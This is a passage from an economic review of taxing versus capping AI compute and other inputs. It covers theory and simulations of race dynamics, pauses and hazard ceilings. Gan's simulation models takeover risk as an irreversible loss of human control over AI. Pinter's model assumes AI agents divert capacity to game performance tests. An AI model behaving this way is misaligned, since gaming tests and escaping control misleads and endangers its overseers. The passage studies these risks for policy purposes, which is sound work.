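The slope *m* measures how fast the cost of each further cut rises. The shock *θ* averages zero, and only the firm knows its value. The interaction term *ω* (omega) is positive for substitutes, where cutting one pollutant makes the other more expensive to cut, and negative for complements. Catalytic converters make two pollutants complements, because they remove nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds together. Scrubbers at power plants neutralise acids but use extra energy, so they raise carbon dioxide emissions.

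Cutting either pollutant by *q* brings society a benefit of *aq* − *kq*²/2. (Ambec and Coria write *b* for this slope, but it is the damage slope *k* of the earlier sections.)

For AI, a cut is the amount by which developers use less of an input than they would without regulation, so a cap on the input sets a minimum cut. A positive *θ* means cuts are expensive because the inputs have become more valuable, as in a boom. Inputs that are substitutes are still substitutes when measured as cuts. If having less training compute makes inference more valuable, then cutting training makes inference more expensive to cut.

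All three policies produce the same average cuts, so they differ only in how the quantities respond to the shock. When *θ* rises by 1, use of each input rises by 1/(*m* + *ω*) under two taxes. Under the mixed policy, the taxed input rises by 1/*m* and the capped one stays where it is. Under two caps, neither changes. If *θ* has a variance of *s*², the expected gain from two taxes over two caps is

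s²(m + ω − k)/(m + ω)²

and the expected gain from the mixed policy over two caps is

s²(m − k)/(2m²).

Ambec and Coria's ranking follows from these two expressions. With substitutes, two caps are best if *k* exceeds *m* + *ω*, two taxes are best otherwise, and the mixed policy never wins. With complements, two caps are best if *k* exceeds *m*. Two taxes are best if *k* is below

m(m² − ω²)/(m² − 2mω − ω²),

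and the mixed policy is best between those limits. The table shows gains over two caps when *m* and *s*² are both 1.

| ω | k | Two taxes | Tax on one, cap on the other | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.40 | +0.20 | Two taxes |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | +0.13 | −0.10 | Two taxes |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | −0.13 | −0.40 | Two caps |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.80 | +0.35 | Two taxes |
| −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.40 | +0.20 | Mixed |
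| −0.5 | 1.2 | −2.80 | −0.10 | Two caps |

In the substitutes example with *k* = 1.2, Weitzman's one-input rule would favour caps. If a boom makes another unit of either input worth 1 more, the ideal response is for each input to rise by 0.37. Under two taxes, each rises by 0.67 rather than 1, because more of one lowers the value of the other. If inference is capped and training is taxed, inference cannot rise, so training rises by the full 1. This mixed policy brings the total closer to the ideal than two taxes do, but it puts the whole increase into training.

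With complements the feedback runs the other way, because more of either training or inference makes the other more valuable. At *k* = 0.6, the ideal response to the same boom is a rise of 0.91 in each input, but under two taxes each rises by 2. Capping one input stops the feedback, so the other rises by 1. Average total compute is the same under both policies, but its standard deviation is 4 under two taxes and 1 under the mixed policy. A regulator who disliked variability in itself would therefore abandon two taxes at an even lower damage slope than the formula's 0.43.

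### Where AI inputs depart from the model

The model applies the same shock to both pollutants. A rush of customers might raise the value of training and inference together, but a new method of reasoning at run time could raise the value of inference alone. The result for substitutes depends heavily on the assumption of a shared shock. With *ω* = 0.5, *k* = 0.6 and unrelated shocks of equal size, two taxes gain nothing over two caps, while the mixed policy still gains 0.2. When only inference becomes more valuable, developers facing two taxes add 1.33 units of inference and drop 0.67 units of training. A cap on either input prevents this substitution.

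With *m* = 1, the mixed policy is best for some damage slopes whenever the correlation between the shocks is below 2*ω*/(1 + *ω*²). That limit is 0.8 for *ω* = 0.5 and 0.38 for *ω* = 0.2. Ambec and Coria's finding that substitutes never call for a mixed policy therefore holds for every damage slope only when the shocks are correlated closely enough.

The 2011 paper also assumes that damages are separable, so the harm from one pollutant does not depend on the amount of the other. This assumption fits AI inputs poorly, because better algorithms make every chip more capable. Suppose damage also includes *c* times the product of the two inputs. The mixed policy's gain stays the same, because the cap holds one factor constant. Two taxes do worse, because *k* + *c* replaces *k* in their formula. In the table's top row, a *c* of 0.6 reduces their gain from 0.40 to 0.13, which makes the mixed policy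 the best of the three. *Prices versus Quantities versus Hybrids in the Presence of Co-pollutants* (Stranlund and Son, 2015) notes that Ambec and Coria extended their model to pollutants with interacting damages in the 2013 journal version.

Training and inference are also unlikely to be as symmetric as the two pollutants. Suppose they are substitutes with *ω* = 0.5 and the same shock, but the damage slope is 3 for training and 0.2 for inference. Capping training and taxing inference then does 0.4 better than two caps, while two taxes do 0.04 worse and taxing training while capping inference does 1 worse. The difference in damage slopes gives the regulator an ordinary Weitzman reason to treat the inputs differently.

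The model also applies only if regulators have a workable way to regulate each input. Nobody has a practical way to meter algorithmic ideas, so the theory of regulating a single input is still the relevant one for compute and algorithms.

### A tax and a cap on the same input

A regulator can also combine a tax and a permit market on one input. Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, proposed a permit market with a price collar, meaning a ceiling and a floor on the permit price. As Stranlund and Son explain, the best such scheme cannot do worse than a tax or a plain permit market, because both are special cases of a price collar. The scheme is a tax if the ceiling equals the floor, and a plain permit market if the two are so far apart that the price never reaches either.

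The earlier one-input example with steep damage (*k* = 2), where a cap of 4 units beat a tax of 8 by 0.5, shows the gain. Suppose the regulator issues 4 permits, sells more at 8.67 and buys them back at 7.33. In a good year the permit price would otherwise reach 9, so developers buy extra permits until they use 4.33 units. In a bad year it would fall to 7, so they sell permits back until they use 3.67. In both years, the value of another unit then equals the damage it does. The scheme beats the cap by 0.17 and the tax by 0.67. With *k* = 0.5 it also beats both, but its lead over the tax is only 0.08, which might not cover the cost of running it.

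Two prices are enough here because there are only two possible shocks. With a wider range of shocks, a single ceiling is too low for some booms and too high for others. Oxera's *Analysis of the Interactions and Combinations of Tax and Permit Trading Instruments* (2018) suggests adding intermediate price steps, so that the permit price follows the damage curve more closely. *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information* (Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton, 2010) shows that under some conditions the best number of steps is infinite, so the price of each additional unit rises linearly as a firm pollutes more. But firms then face different prices for their last unit, which makes the total cut in pollution more expensive than necessary.

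Kennedy and colleagues compare their scheme with one that Weitzman proposed in 1978, which combines a tax with a penalty for firms that miss their individual quantity targets. Ambec and Coria (2013) use a version of Weitzman's scheme. In theory such a scheme can reach the ideal outcome whatever shock occurs, but Stranlund and Son know of no regulator that has adopted it.

Stranlund and Son also work out when permits with a price ceiling and floor are the best way to regulate one pollutant if another is already regulated. Applied to AI, their answer depends on how inference is already regulated. If inference is under a fixed cap, these permits are best for training, unless each extra unit of training adds the same amount of damage, in which case a plain tax is best.

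If a tax covers inference, the best policy for training depends on how the two inputs interact. With *m* = 1 and the same shock to both inputs, a plain tax on training is best when training's damage slope is no more than *ω* times that of inference. If damage slopes upward for both inputs, only substitutes can meet this condition. For complements, a plain permit market is best when inference's damage slope is steep enough; with *ω* = −0.5, it has to be at least 3. Between these two cases, permits with price limits are best.

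The strictness of the existing rule affects how much training to allow, but not which instrument to use. If the inputs are substitutes and a loose cap has left inference above its ideal level, the regulator should allow less training than would otherwise be ideal, because plentiful inference makes training less valuable. If a low tax is the cause instead, the regulator should allow more, because restricting training would lead developers to use even more inference. With *ω* = 0.5 and all the other slopes at 1, the regulator should allow 0.25 units less training for each excess unit of inference under the loose cap, and 0.29 units more under the low tax.

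### Not knowing whether the inputs are substitutes

In the second half of their 2011 paper, Ambec and Coria remove the cost shock and make the regulator uncertain about the interaction *ω*, which the regulator has known so far. In the case they solve completely, *ω* is equally likely to be *δ* or −*δ*, so the regulator does not know whether the pollutants are substitutes or complements.

For example, suppose that *m* = 1, *δ* = 0.5, *k* = 0.6 and *a* = 16. Caps that cut each input by 10 cost developers 150 in total if the inputs are substitutes and 50 if they are complements. A tax of 10 on each input leaves the size of the cuts uncertain, at 6.7 each if the inputs are substitutes and 20 each if they are complements.

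Ambec and Coria conclude that two caps are best when *k* exceeds *m*, two taxes are best when *k* is well below *m*, and the mixed policy is best in between. In the example, the mixed policy is best when *k* is between 0.48 and 1. At *k* = 0.6, the expected benefit minus cost is 165 under the mixed policy and 160 under either two caps or two taxes.

This ranking depends on a tax that is too high. Ambec and Coria set each tax equal to the benefit of another unit of cuts at the capped quantity, so each tax is 10 in this example. That is the right rate when only *θ* is uncertain. When *ω* is uncertain, developers overshoot by 10 if the inputs are complements and fall short by 3.3 if they are substitutes, so the average cut is 13.3. Lowering both taxes to 8 gives cuts of 16 for complements and 5.3 for substitutes, and raises the net benefit to 170.7, compared with 165.3 under the best mixed policy.

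The middle range disappears for other values too. When the regulator sets every tax and cap at its best level, two taxes do best whenever *k* is below *m*, and two caps do best whenever it is above. The mixed policy's net benefit is exactly halfway between theirs. So in this model, not knowing how the inputs interact is no reason to mix the instruments. A regulator who is also unsure whether *k* is above or below *m* might still choose the mixed policy as a hedge.

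### The policy with the best guarantee

Kang considers a regulator who cannot put odds on the possible links between users' demand for a good and the harm they do with it. A regulator who does not know how inputs interact can be in this position. In the simple model of the previous section, if the correlation between the shocks exceeds the degree of substitution, training compute is more harmful when it is more valuable; otherwise, it is less harmful when it is more valuable. A regulator who knows neither number cannot tell which is true.

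Asking users how harmful they are would not help, because they would give whatever answer got them the best terms. The regulator therefore knows only the demand for the good and the average harm per unit, *μ*, and judges each policy by its worst case.

For a harmful good, the worst case is that the heaviest users do all the harm. Expected harm per user is then *μ* times the largest amount that anyone uses. Restricting a lighter user makes that user worse off without reducing the expected harm. The best policy is therefore a ceiling, with no tax on use below it.

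The five developers from the previous section, who would use 20, 14, 8, 5 and 3 units without regulation, illustrate the result. Suppose their harm per unit averages 2.8, so their individual rates add up to 14. Kang's ceiling is then 10 units, and the natural alternative is a tax of 2.8. As calculated earlier, developers lose 58 in value under the ceiling and 19.6 under the tax. The table adds those losses to the harm.

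| Who does the harm | No rule | Cap of 10 each | Tax of 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the largest developer | 280 | 198 | 260.4 |
| All five, equally per unit | 140 | 158.8 | 120.4 |
| Only the smallest developer | 42 | 100 | 22.4 |

The cap has the best worst case, at 198. If the regulator also knew that heavier users did no more harm per unit than lighter ones, it could rule out the top row. Equal harm would then be the worst possibility, and the tax would be best. Kang proves more generally that a uniform tax equal to the average harm is best when the regulator knows that demand and harm per unit are negatively linked, and that a cap is best when it knows they are positively linked or knows nothing about the link. Combining the two is not best in any of these cases.

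Despite its guarantee, the cap is worse than no rule at all if harm is equal per unit. A regulator who divided all the probability between the top and middle rows, and had to choose between these two rules, would prefer the cap only if they gave the top row more than a 38% chance. That belief seems reasonable for frontier AI, but it is a judgement about who causes the harm, which is what the worst-case method is meant to avoid.

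The best policy is again a combination if the regulator knows an upper limit on the harm any user can do per unit. Kang shows that the worst case then spreads the harm over a group of the heaviest users, but does not work out the resulting policy. In the example, if no developer can do more than 7 of harm per unit, the best rule gives every developer 7.5 units free and charges 7 for each unit above that. Its worst case is 189, against 198 for the cap and 218 for the tax. This rule approaches a plain cap as the limit on harm rises, and becomes a plain tax if the limit is no higher than the average.

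Kang applies the same reasoning to Weitzman's setting, where the regulator is unsure about a whole industry. Even if each unit of pollution does the same harm regardless of the total, a fixed quantity has the best worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know how the cost of cutting pollution is related to the harm pollution does. Suppose developers would use 5 units in a boom and 3 in a slump under a tax, but 4 in both under a cap. The tax's flexibility is worth 0.5 to them on average. But if a unit does 16 of harm in a boom and none in a slump, the tax also adds 8 of expected harm.

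Kang cautions that the result does not excuse regulators from collecting data, and that they should weigh the cost of better information against the value of a better-targeted rule. For AI, even the information the model assumes regulators already have is hard to get. A health agency can estimate the average benefit of a vaccine from trials, but no comparable estimate exists for the average harm from a unit of training compute. Without one, Kang's theory can support choosing a ceiling rather than a tax, but cannot determine how high the ceiling should be.

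## Simulations of rules on AI compute

When researchers have no measurements of the harm from compute, they can assume values for it and calculate how a rule would change the risk. They have done this with three models of AI development. In each model, risk also depends on something besides the regulated compute: how much effort developers put into safety, how productive that effort is, or the prices of the goods that AI helps to make.

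None of the three simulations includes demand shocks, so they do not test Weitzman's comparison directly. In two of them, developers can also use compute to make their models safer, whereas in the theory in the earlier sections every unit of compute added to the danger. A rule that makes compute scarce may therefore leave developers with less of it for safety.

### The price of compute in a race

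Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who race to build a new AI system. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1 unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and every developer suffers a loss. In the main version any developer can cause the disaster, and in a second version only the winner can.

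Performance grows with the compute a developer spends on it, raised to a power *β*. The odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are

A × (safety compute)^α / (performance)^θ.

The exponent *θ* (unrelated to the cost shock in the previous section) measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If *θ* is 1, a system with twice the performance has half the odds of being safe, unless its developer spends more on safety. *A* is a constant.

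When the developers are identical, more expensive compute lowers the chance of disaster if and only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. A higher price leads developers to buy less compute for both safety and performance. Less safety compute makes their systems more dangerous, while less performance compute makes them less dangerous. The second effect outweighs the first when *θ* is high enough. If safety and performance both grow with the square root of compute, the threshold is *θ* = 1.

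The size of the effect matters as much as its direction. Suppose two identical developers have square-root returns, and each would lose as much from a disaster as winning would be worth. *A* is chosen so that the chance of disaster starts at 9.8%. For these illustrative values, the model gives the following chances of disaster.

| Change in price | θ = 2 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% | 9.8% |
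| All compute costs twice as much | 8.7% | 10.9% |
| Only performance compute costs twice as much | 7.6% | 8.8% |

Doubling the price of all compute roughly halves what each developer buys but changes the chance of disaster by only about one percentage point. Developers undo part of the effect by changing how they divide their compute. With *θ* = 2, the higher price makes their systems safer, so they cut safety's share from 43% to 36% and put the difference into the race. With *θ* = 0.5, they raise safety's share from 26% to 29%, but not enough to make up for the lost compute.

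A cap would do no better in this model. If a regulator limited each developer to the total it buys at the higher price, developers would divide that total the same way and the risk would be the same.

In the bottom row, a tax on performance compute alone lowers the risk in both columns. But the regulator would have to distinguish compute used for performance from compute used for safety, and developers would have a reason to describe capability research as safety research. Jensen and colleagues note that this problem remains even if the regulator knows everything else about the developers, because the same chips serve both purposes.

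There is little evidence about the value of *θ*. The assumption that safety grows with a power of compute comes from a few benchmarks for language models. Jensen and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues (2022), who found that helpful and harmless models improve at similar rates as they get larger. That result is about how a chatbot answers users, and the odds of a disaster could change quite differently as models get larger.

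A regulator might also charge developers different prices, as any tax with exemptions does. A large enough subsidy to one developer brings the chance of disaster close to zero, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. This assumes a fixed prize. A developer who also valued performance for its own sake would keep trying to improve it even after its rivals had fallen behind.

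Smaller subsidies are riskier. A small subsidy to a developer only slightly more cautious than its rivals can raise the risk, because the rivals cut corners to keep up. When safety becomes much harder to achieve as performance rises, subsidising the leader is better than subsidising a laggard, but in the paper's example no subsidy is better still. All these findings come from solving the model at many test points, not from mathematical proofs.

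In a summary of *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen concludes that simply changing the price of compute does not look like an especially promising way to improve safety. A discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better, because it rewards safety itself, whereas a tax on all compute also makes safety work more expensive.

### State hazard and step hazard

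Jensen and colleagues treat the race as a single decision, so their model cannot show what happens when a rule delays progress. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) follows one frontier lab month by month through a "takeoff", from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The lab's compute doubles every six months. Without regulation, half of it goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. The speed of capability research varies with the square root of the compute it receives. The lab's own models also speed up this research, making it ten times as fast on the same compute by the end of the simulation.

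The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard at any moment is the chance per month that it happens, given that it has not happened already. Hazards add up over time, and a total of *H* gives a probability of 1 − e^(−*H*) that the catastrophe has happened. For example, a total of 1.39 gives a probability of 75%.

Gan divides the hazard into two parts, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given capability in operation, and it builds up for as long as the model is in use. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, not how long the advance takes, so slower progress prolongs exposure to state hazard but leaves step hazard unchanged.

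Slowing down therefore increases state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. By itself, a slower takeoff is more dangerous. It becomes safer only if the lab uses the extra months to learn something that makes its models less dangerous. The full hazard is

(state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−S),

where *S* is the lab's stock of safety knowledge, which protects every later model as well as the current one.

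The compute shares and growth rates are Gan's own illustrative values, but the risk estimates come from the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development. It judges that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of catastrophe, and that a system of capped risk, checked by outside assessors, would reduce this to about 40%. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that, to produce this reduction, a month of safety research at the usual 5% share of compute must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. In the model, half of the learning from this research needs no dedicated compute and the rest has diminishing returns, so a lab that put all its compute into safety would learn only 2.7 times as fast.

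### Limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute

One rule Gan simulates, adapted from a proposal by the AI Futures Project, sets minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research. Under this rule, safety research rises from 5% to 25% of compute, and capability research falls from 50% to 7.7%. In effect, the rule caps compute for capability research and requires more for safety research.

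The cut divides the speed of capability research by the square root of 50/7.7, or 2.55. This would stretch an 18-month takeoff to 46 months if compute were constant, but compute quadruples every year, which doubles the speed of research at any given share. In units that account for this growth, the full-speed takeoff requires 2^(18/12) − 1 = 1.83 units of research time. Under the floors it requires 2.55 times as many, or 4.66. Since 2^(30/12) − 1 = 4.66, the lab finishes the takeoff after 30 months, a year later than at full speed.

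In the first case, safety research achieves nothing. Step hazard contributes 0.69 to the total, the same as at full speed. State hazard rises by about a third, from 0.69 to 0.93, because the lab spends longer at every level of capability. The probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, from 75% to about 80%. The increase would be larger if the delay were spread evenly, but most of the delay comes early. The lab spends 2.5 times as long with its weakest model as it would at full speed, and only 1.3 times as long with its strongest.

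If safety research is as productive as Gan's fitted value implies, the same floors reduce the probability from 75% to 16%. At full speed, the lab learns at the usual rate for 18 months, and by the end its knowledge divides the hazard by 4.7. Under the floors, it learns at 1.6 times that rate for 30 months, and its knowledge divides the hazard by 65.

When Gan moves compute from customers to safety research and leaves capability research alone, the probability falls by 29 points, compared with 59 points under the floors, which also slow capability research. The slowdown therefore roughly doubles the benefit when safety research works as expected. When safety research achieves nothing, the slowdown causes all of the harm, because moving compute away from customers then does not affect the risk.

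The direction of the 5.4-point change is more reliable than its size. Gan proves that a constant limit on capability research raises the risk whenever safety research is unproductive and operating a model carries some hazard. The 5.4-point figure assumes that a full-speed takeoff without any safety knowledge has a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the hazards instead stay at their original values, catastrophe is 99.6% likely at full speed and the floors add only 0.24 points. With a 36-month takeoff, the increase is 1.7 points.

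### Why an early pause can help when safety research fails

A pause can cause the same one-year delay but have the opposite effect on risk. Suppose again that safety research achieves nothing, and the lab stops capability research for the first 12 months. Its existing model is weak, with a state hazard of 0.00235 a month, so waiting a year adds only 0.028 to the total.

By the time research resumes, compute has quadrupled and the lab works twice as fast. It finishes in 11 months instead of 18, so it spends less time with the dangerous models near the end. This lowers the total by 0.201, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, even though nobody learned anything about safety during the pause.

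A 12-month pause raises the risk instead of lowering it if it starts after month 12.8, because the lab then spends the year operating a more dangerous model. Starting the pause at month 15 adds 7.7 points to the risk.

Another way to slow research is to make the lab use older models for it. A 21-month lag also uses up a year, but most of the delay comes near the end, when capability is rising fastest. If safety research achieves nothing, the lag raises the probability by 16.8 percentage points.

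The result for the early pause depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that compute keeps growing while the lab waits. If compute stopped growing, the pause would only add exposure. A lab that expected to stop for a year might well order fewer chips, so the true effect probably lies between the two cases. The second assumption is that step hazard is proportional to speed. If rapid progress were disproportionately dangerous because testers could not keep up with new models, the fast catch-up after the pause could cancel or reverse the gain.

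### Fixing the dates or fixing the hazard

The floors and the pause produce the same delay whatever safety research achieves, so the level of risk is uncertain. Gan compares them with a ceiling on the hazard. When the lab reaches the ceiling, it slows its capability research just enough to stay there and moves the freed compute into safety research. This fixes the monthly hazard but leaves the dates uncertain, much as Weitzman's taxes and caps each fix one quantity and leave the other uncertain.

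Gan sets the ceiling at a hazard of 4.9% a month for three frontier companies together, or about 1.6% each. At the fitted productivity, this ceiling delays the takeoff by 12 months, as the floors do. The table shows how the two rules perform when safety research is less productive. In each row, developing AI at full speed still has a 75% chance of catastrophe.

| Productivity of safety research | Delay under the floors | Catastrophe under the floors | Delay under the ceiling | Catastrophe under the ceiling |
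|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 12 months | 16% | 12 months | 65% |
| Half | 12 months | 40% | 25 months | 82% |
| A quarter | 12 months | 60% | 52 months | 95% |
| Zero | 12 months | 80% | Never finishes | – |

The ceiling on danger leaves more total danger than the rule about compute shares because it only limits danger in each month. At the fitted productivity, the lab reaches the ceiling in month 13 and stays there for about 17 months while operating an already powerful model. If safety research is weaker, it stays there longer. The floors on compute shares slow the lab from the start, when its models are less dangerous, and build up safety knowledge in the meantime.

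The comparison also depends on how Gan sets the hazards. With the original hazards rather than the rescaled ones, and productivity at half the fitted value, the ceiling lowers the probability of catastrophe from 94% at full speed to 88%, instead of raising it. However, the delay grows to 33 months.

Gan repeats the exercise for ten versions of the safety technology, adjusting each rule to cause a year of delay in every version. The table gives the percentage-point change in the probability of catastrophe for five of these versions. The pause in the table lasts 12 months and moves the compute from capability research to safety research.

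| Version of the safety technology | Floors | Pause with safety research | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted scenario | −58.6 | −54.8 | −10.5 |
| Safety research a quarter as productive | −15.3 | −20.8 | +24.5 |
| Half of safety knowledge lost as models advance | −47.2 | −41.9 | +1.9 |
| A fifth of safety compute also advances capability | −58.6 | −48.7 | +23.9 |
| Safety research improves with total compute | −70.9 | −67.8 | −73.7 |

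The floors reduce the risk in all ten versions, by 15 to 71 points. None of the ten includes the case where safety research achieves nothing, so these results don't conflict with the 5.4-point rise found in that case. When safety research has a hundredth of the fitted productivity, the floors still raise the risk by 4.6 points. They begin to help somewhere between a hundredth and a quarter of the fitted productivity, and nobody has measured how productive real safety research is on that scale.

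The ceiling does best in the last row, where each year of delay makes safety research more productive because the lab has more compute to do it with. Safety research therefore benefits more from a rule that delays development late than from one that delays it early.

### Promising a ceiling and a deadline together

The ceiling performs poorly partly because the simulated lab carries on as usual until it reaches the limit. Gan also considers a lab that prepares in advance. This lab puts all its compute into safety research for the first 12 months. It then follows the full-speed path a year late, which takes only 12.5% of its compute because the total has quadrupled, and puts the rest into safety.

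At the fitted productivity of safety research, this plan keeps the hazard below the ceiling throughout and leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe. The plan still works if safety research is only 0.69 times as productive, but the chance of catastrophe rises to 8%. Customers get no service until month 30, and over five years they lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received.

If safety research is too unproductive, no plan can meet the ceiling without delaying development by more than a year. Before any safety research, operating the final model carries about 57 times the permitted hazard, so the lab has to halve that hazard almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with all compute devoted to safety, so the lab needs at least 17 months. It has 30 months in total, the usual 18 plus the 12 that a foreign rival would need to catch up. Those 30 months would be too few if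 the productivity of safety research were less than 0.57 times its fitted value. A regulator who could not rule that out would have to give up either the ceiling or the 30-month deadline.

The two kinds of rule also need different information. To enforce a ceiling, assessors must estimate the hazard, and there is no agreed way to do that. A regulator enforcing the floors must sort compute into safety research, capability research and service to customers. Telling training from inference is feasible, but telling safety research from capability research is harder. In the version of the simulation where a fifth of safety compute also advances capability, the floors do as well as before because Gan adjusts them to keep the year of delay. A regulator who didn't know about the overlap would set them too loosely.

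The sizes of Gan's effects depend on judgments. The 75% probability is much higher than many other estimates. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5 to 10%. If the full-speed probability is lower and the ceiling is tightened to match, the productivity thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same, but the changes in percentage points would be smaller because a rule can't cut a 25% risk by 59 points. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* is a single-author working paper. Gan used an AI model to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, then checked the output.

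A more basic limit is that the simulations assume compute grows at the same rate under every rule. A cap on capability research's share of compute does not cap the amount it uses, so a lab could restore its original speed by acquiring 6.5 times as much compute and keeping to the required percentages. Few labs could do that quickly, but any extra growth would shorten the delay that the floors are meant to create. A limit on the absolute amount would prevent this, although better algorithms would still weaken its effect.

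### A charge on one of two sectors

A rule on compute can also change behaviour in parts of the economy it does not cover. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. The agents use some of it for the firm's work and divert the rest to tasks the owner does not want, such as passing performance tests without solving the underlying problem. A loss that destroys part of everyone's income becomes more likely as the agents divert more capacity in total.

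Each firm chooses how much capacity to install and ignores its effect on the shared risk. With only one sector, firms normally install too much, and a small coordinated reduction makes people better off. A tax on capacity is one way to achieve that reduction.

The answer can change when there are two sectors. In Pinter's illustration, one sector makes software, the other makes consumer devices, and the final product needs both. A unit of diverted capacity adds the same amount to the common risk in either sector, but agents in software divert about 61% of their capacity, while those in devices divert 0.25%.

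An extra unit of capacity in software raises total diversion by 0.634 units, while an extra unit in devices lowers it by 0.021 units. More capacity in devices means more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. Useful work in software then pays better, and because the agents care about their firms' profits as well as their own test scores, they divert less.

Pinter calculates the effect of a small charge per unit of capacity, with the revenue returned to households. Each figure is the rate of change per unit of charge.

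| | Charge on software | Charge on devices | Same charge on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software capacity | −0.440 | +0.021 | −0.419 |
| Device capacity | +0.019 | −0.484 | −0.465 |
| Total diversion | −0.279 | +0.024 | −0.256 |
| Welfare | +0.029 | −0.007 | +0.022 |

A charge on devices adds to total diversion in two ways. It moves some investment into software, which adds 0.013. This is leakage of the kind in Meunier's model. It also reduces the number of devices, so software is less scarce and its agents have less reason to do useful work. This second effect adds 0.010 and would occur even if software firms installed no extra capacity.

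The uniform charge does nearly as well as the charge on software alone, and it does not require the regulator to tell the sectors apart. Pinter tried 27 combinations of how strongly the agents value their test scores, and a small uniform charge raised welfare in all of them. The gains are small. A charge equal to 10% of the average marginal cost of installing capacity raises welfare about as much as a 0.047% rise in consumption would.

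About 94% of the welfare gain from expanding the device sector comes from the effect on prices and production, and only 6% from the lower common risk. A small expansion of devices raised welfare in 25 of the 27 combinations but reduced diversion in only 14 of them. A regulator who cared only about the common risk would therefore have less reason to exempt the sector.

The effect also depends on how easily buyers can replace one good with the other. With the labour share in Pinter's example, the reversal is impossible once the elasticity of substitution reaches 3.5. At that elasticity, a 1% rise in a good's relative price cuts relative demand for it by 3.5%. The price of software then rises too little to offset the higher wages that expansion brings.

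Total diversion can also be a poor measure of risk. When Pinter assumes that a unit diverted in software is a tenth as risky as one diverted in devices, expanding devices lowers total diversion but raises the probability of a common loss. A regulator who weighted both sectors equally would mistake this for a reduction in risk.

Pinter chose illustrative numbers to show that the reversal can happen. Software agents that waste 61% of their capacity are an extreme case. As a rough check on the one-sector model, Pinter asked four large language models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers implied that agents would divert between 1% and 6.6%. Those answers are not evidence about how real AI agents behave. Pinter says setting different rates for different sectors would require precise calibration to real data.

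## Measured links between compute, algorithms, inference and data

The theory and the simulations both take the links between inputs as given. In the theory, the choice between a cap and a tax depends on whether the inputs are substitutes or complements and on how closely their demand shocks are correlated. Several measurements provide evidence on substitution, most of it indirect, but very few provide evidence on correlation.

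### Research compute and research labour

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, introduced earlier for two goods, also measures how easily one input replaces another. Suppose a lab uses 100 chips per researcher, and a tax doubles the cost of a chip relative to a researcher's wage. If *σ* is 2, the lab cuts its chips per researcher by a factor of 2², to 25. If *σ* is 0.5, it cuts them by a factor of 2^0.5, to about 71. If *σ* is zero, it keeps all 100.

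The elasticity also determines whether a lab can make up for a compute cap by adding labour. Suppose compute and labour start out equally important to a lab's research, and a cap halves its compute. With the same staff, research output falls by 27% if *σ* is 2 and by 33% if *σ* is 0.5. The elasticity matters more once the lab can hire, or can run AI systems that do research. The lab can then get back to its old output with 67% more labour if *σ* is 2, but no finite amount of labour is enough if *σ* is 0.5.

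In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each firm's research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the rental price of compute. If firms minimise their costs, *σ* is how strongly compute per employee responds to that ratio.

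The first version assumes that a unit of compute is equally useful in research whatever the size of the leading models. It gives a *σ* of 2.58, so the tax in the example would cut the lab from 100 chips per researcher to 17. The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading models, so it divides research compute by the compute of a full training run. It gives a *σ* of −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour cannot replace such experiments at all.

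Sampling error doesn't explain the gap, because even with the larger of the two standard errors that Whitfill and Wu report for each estimate, the first stays above 1 and the second below it. The estimates differ because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Suppose that over some years the price of compute halves, wages double, the largest training run becomes ten times as big, and a lab responds by giving each researcher ten times as much compute. Compute now costs a quarter of what it did relative to wages, so the lab seems to have switched heavily to the cheaper input, and *σ* comes out at 1.7. But a full-size experiment costs 2.5 times as much relative to wages, and each researcher can still run the same number of them, so *σ* is zero when the input is measured in full-size experiments.

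Neither version is clearly right. If the first were, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed its estimate, but the estimate fell sharply. The second version has worse data. Whitfill and Wu assumed, from one press report of OpenAI's spending, that every firm's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the second regression and explains nearly all the variation, leaving little for prices to explain. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is much higher than a third, with about 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio would not affect the results if it were constant, but one that changed over the decade could distort both.

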